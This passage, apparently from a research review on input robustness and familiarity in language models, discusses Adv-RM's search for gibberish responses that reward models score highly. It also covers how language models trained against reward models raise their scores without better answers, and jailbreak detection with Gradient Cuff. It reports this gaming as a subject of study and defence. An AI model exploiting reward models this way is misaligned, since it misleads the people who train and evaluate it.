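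Adv-RM searched for whole responses with high scores. Bukharin and colleagues did not measure local robustness by testing how much a small edit would change those scores, so the gibberish might lose its high score after one edit or keep it after many. The result shows that bad responses can get high scores, but not whether testing for fragility would identify them. It resembles Hein and colleagues' finding that image classifiers can be highly confident about noise.

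Disagreement between reward models predicted quality only for unusual responses. In an experiment that used a stronger reward model to judge quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the unusual ones, which came from Adv-RM. A detector based on disagreement might therefore flag extreme cases well but be of little use for the rest.

Adding about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as examples of bad answers made the reward model harder to exploit. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. Language models could train against the improved reward model for two to three times as many steps before they began raising their scores without improving their answers. The process took about three times as much computation as conventional training. Adv-RM can miss bad responses that both reward models rate highly,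 because the models don't disagree about them.

### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar text

Neither set of reward-model experiments compares the radii of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues applied small changes only to benchmark inputs, and Bukharin and colleagues did not apply any to their unfamiliar responses.

The jailbreak experiments have a different limitation, because some of the harmful prompts were also unfamiliar. Hu and colleagues' malicious prompts included encoded requests and requests in languages that they describe as rare in the models' training. Without harmless prompts in the same forms, one can't tell whether Gradient Cuff responded to the harmful content or the unusual form.

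Recent work confirms that language models can be fragile on ordinary prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested was sensitive to perturbations on every benchmark. Changes to the surface form of the text had the largest effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between two equivalent ways of formatting a prompt. It also cites earlier tests in which Llama 2's sensitivity to wording rose slightly as the model grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, so more capable models are not necessarily more stable.

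Two other works come closer to comparing inputs by familiarity. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that prompts with higher average performance are more stable when their style changes. This would fit the robustness assumption if models perform better on familiar prompts. But performance is only a rough guide to familiarity, and a prompt with 98% average accuracy has less room to vary than one with 60%.

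*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often models retract earlier judgements under perturbations involving fictional or synthetic statements. The synthetic statements, which were less familiar to the models, caused about as many retractions as the fictional ones, or more. However, the experiment varied the familiarity of the perturbation, whereas the robustness assumption concerns the familiarity of the input being perturbed.

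As of October 2026, no study seems to have directly compared familiar and unfamiliar prompts under the same set of changes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small changes to each of 20 prompts and recorded the largest shift in GPT-4o-mini's output probabilities for each prompt. These shifts averaged 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.139 between prompts. If familiar and unfamiliar prompts both varied this much, a study would need about 120 prompts per group to detect a difference of 0.05 between their averages 80% of the time. It would also need a stronger search for the change that causes the largest shift, because five sampled changes can miss it. Researchers could choose the groups most easily for a model whose training text is public, because they could check which prompts resemble that text.
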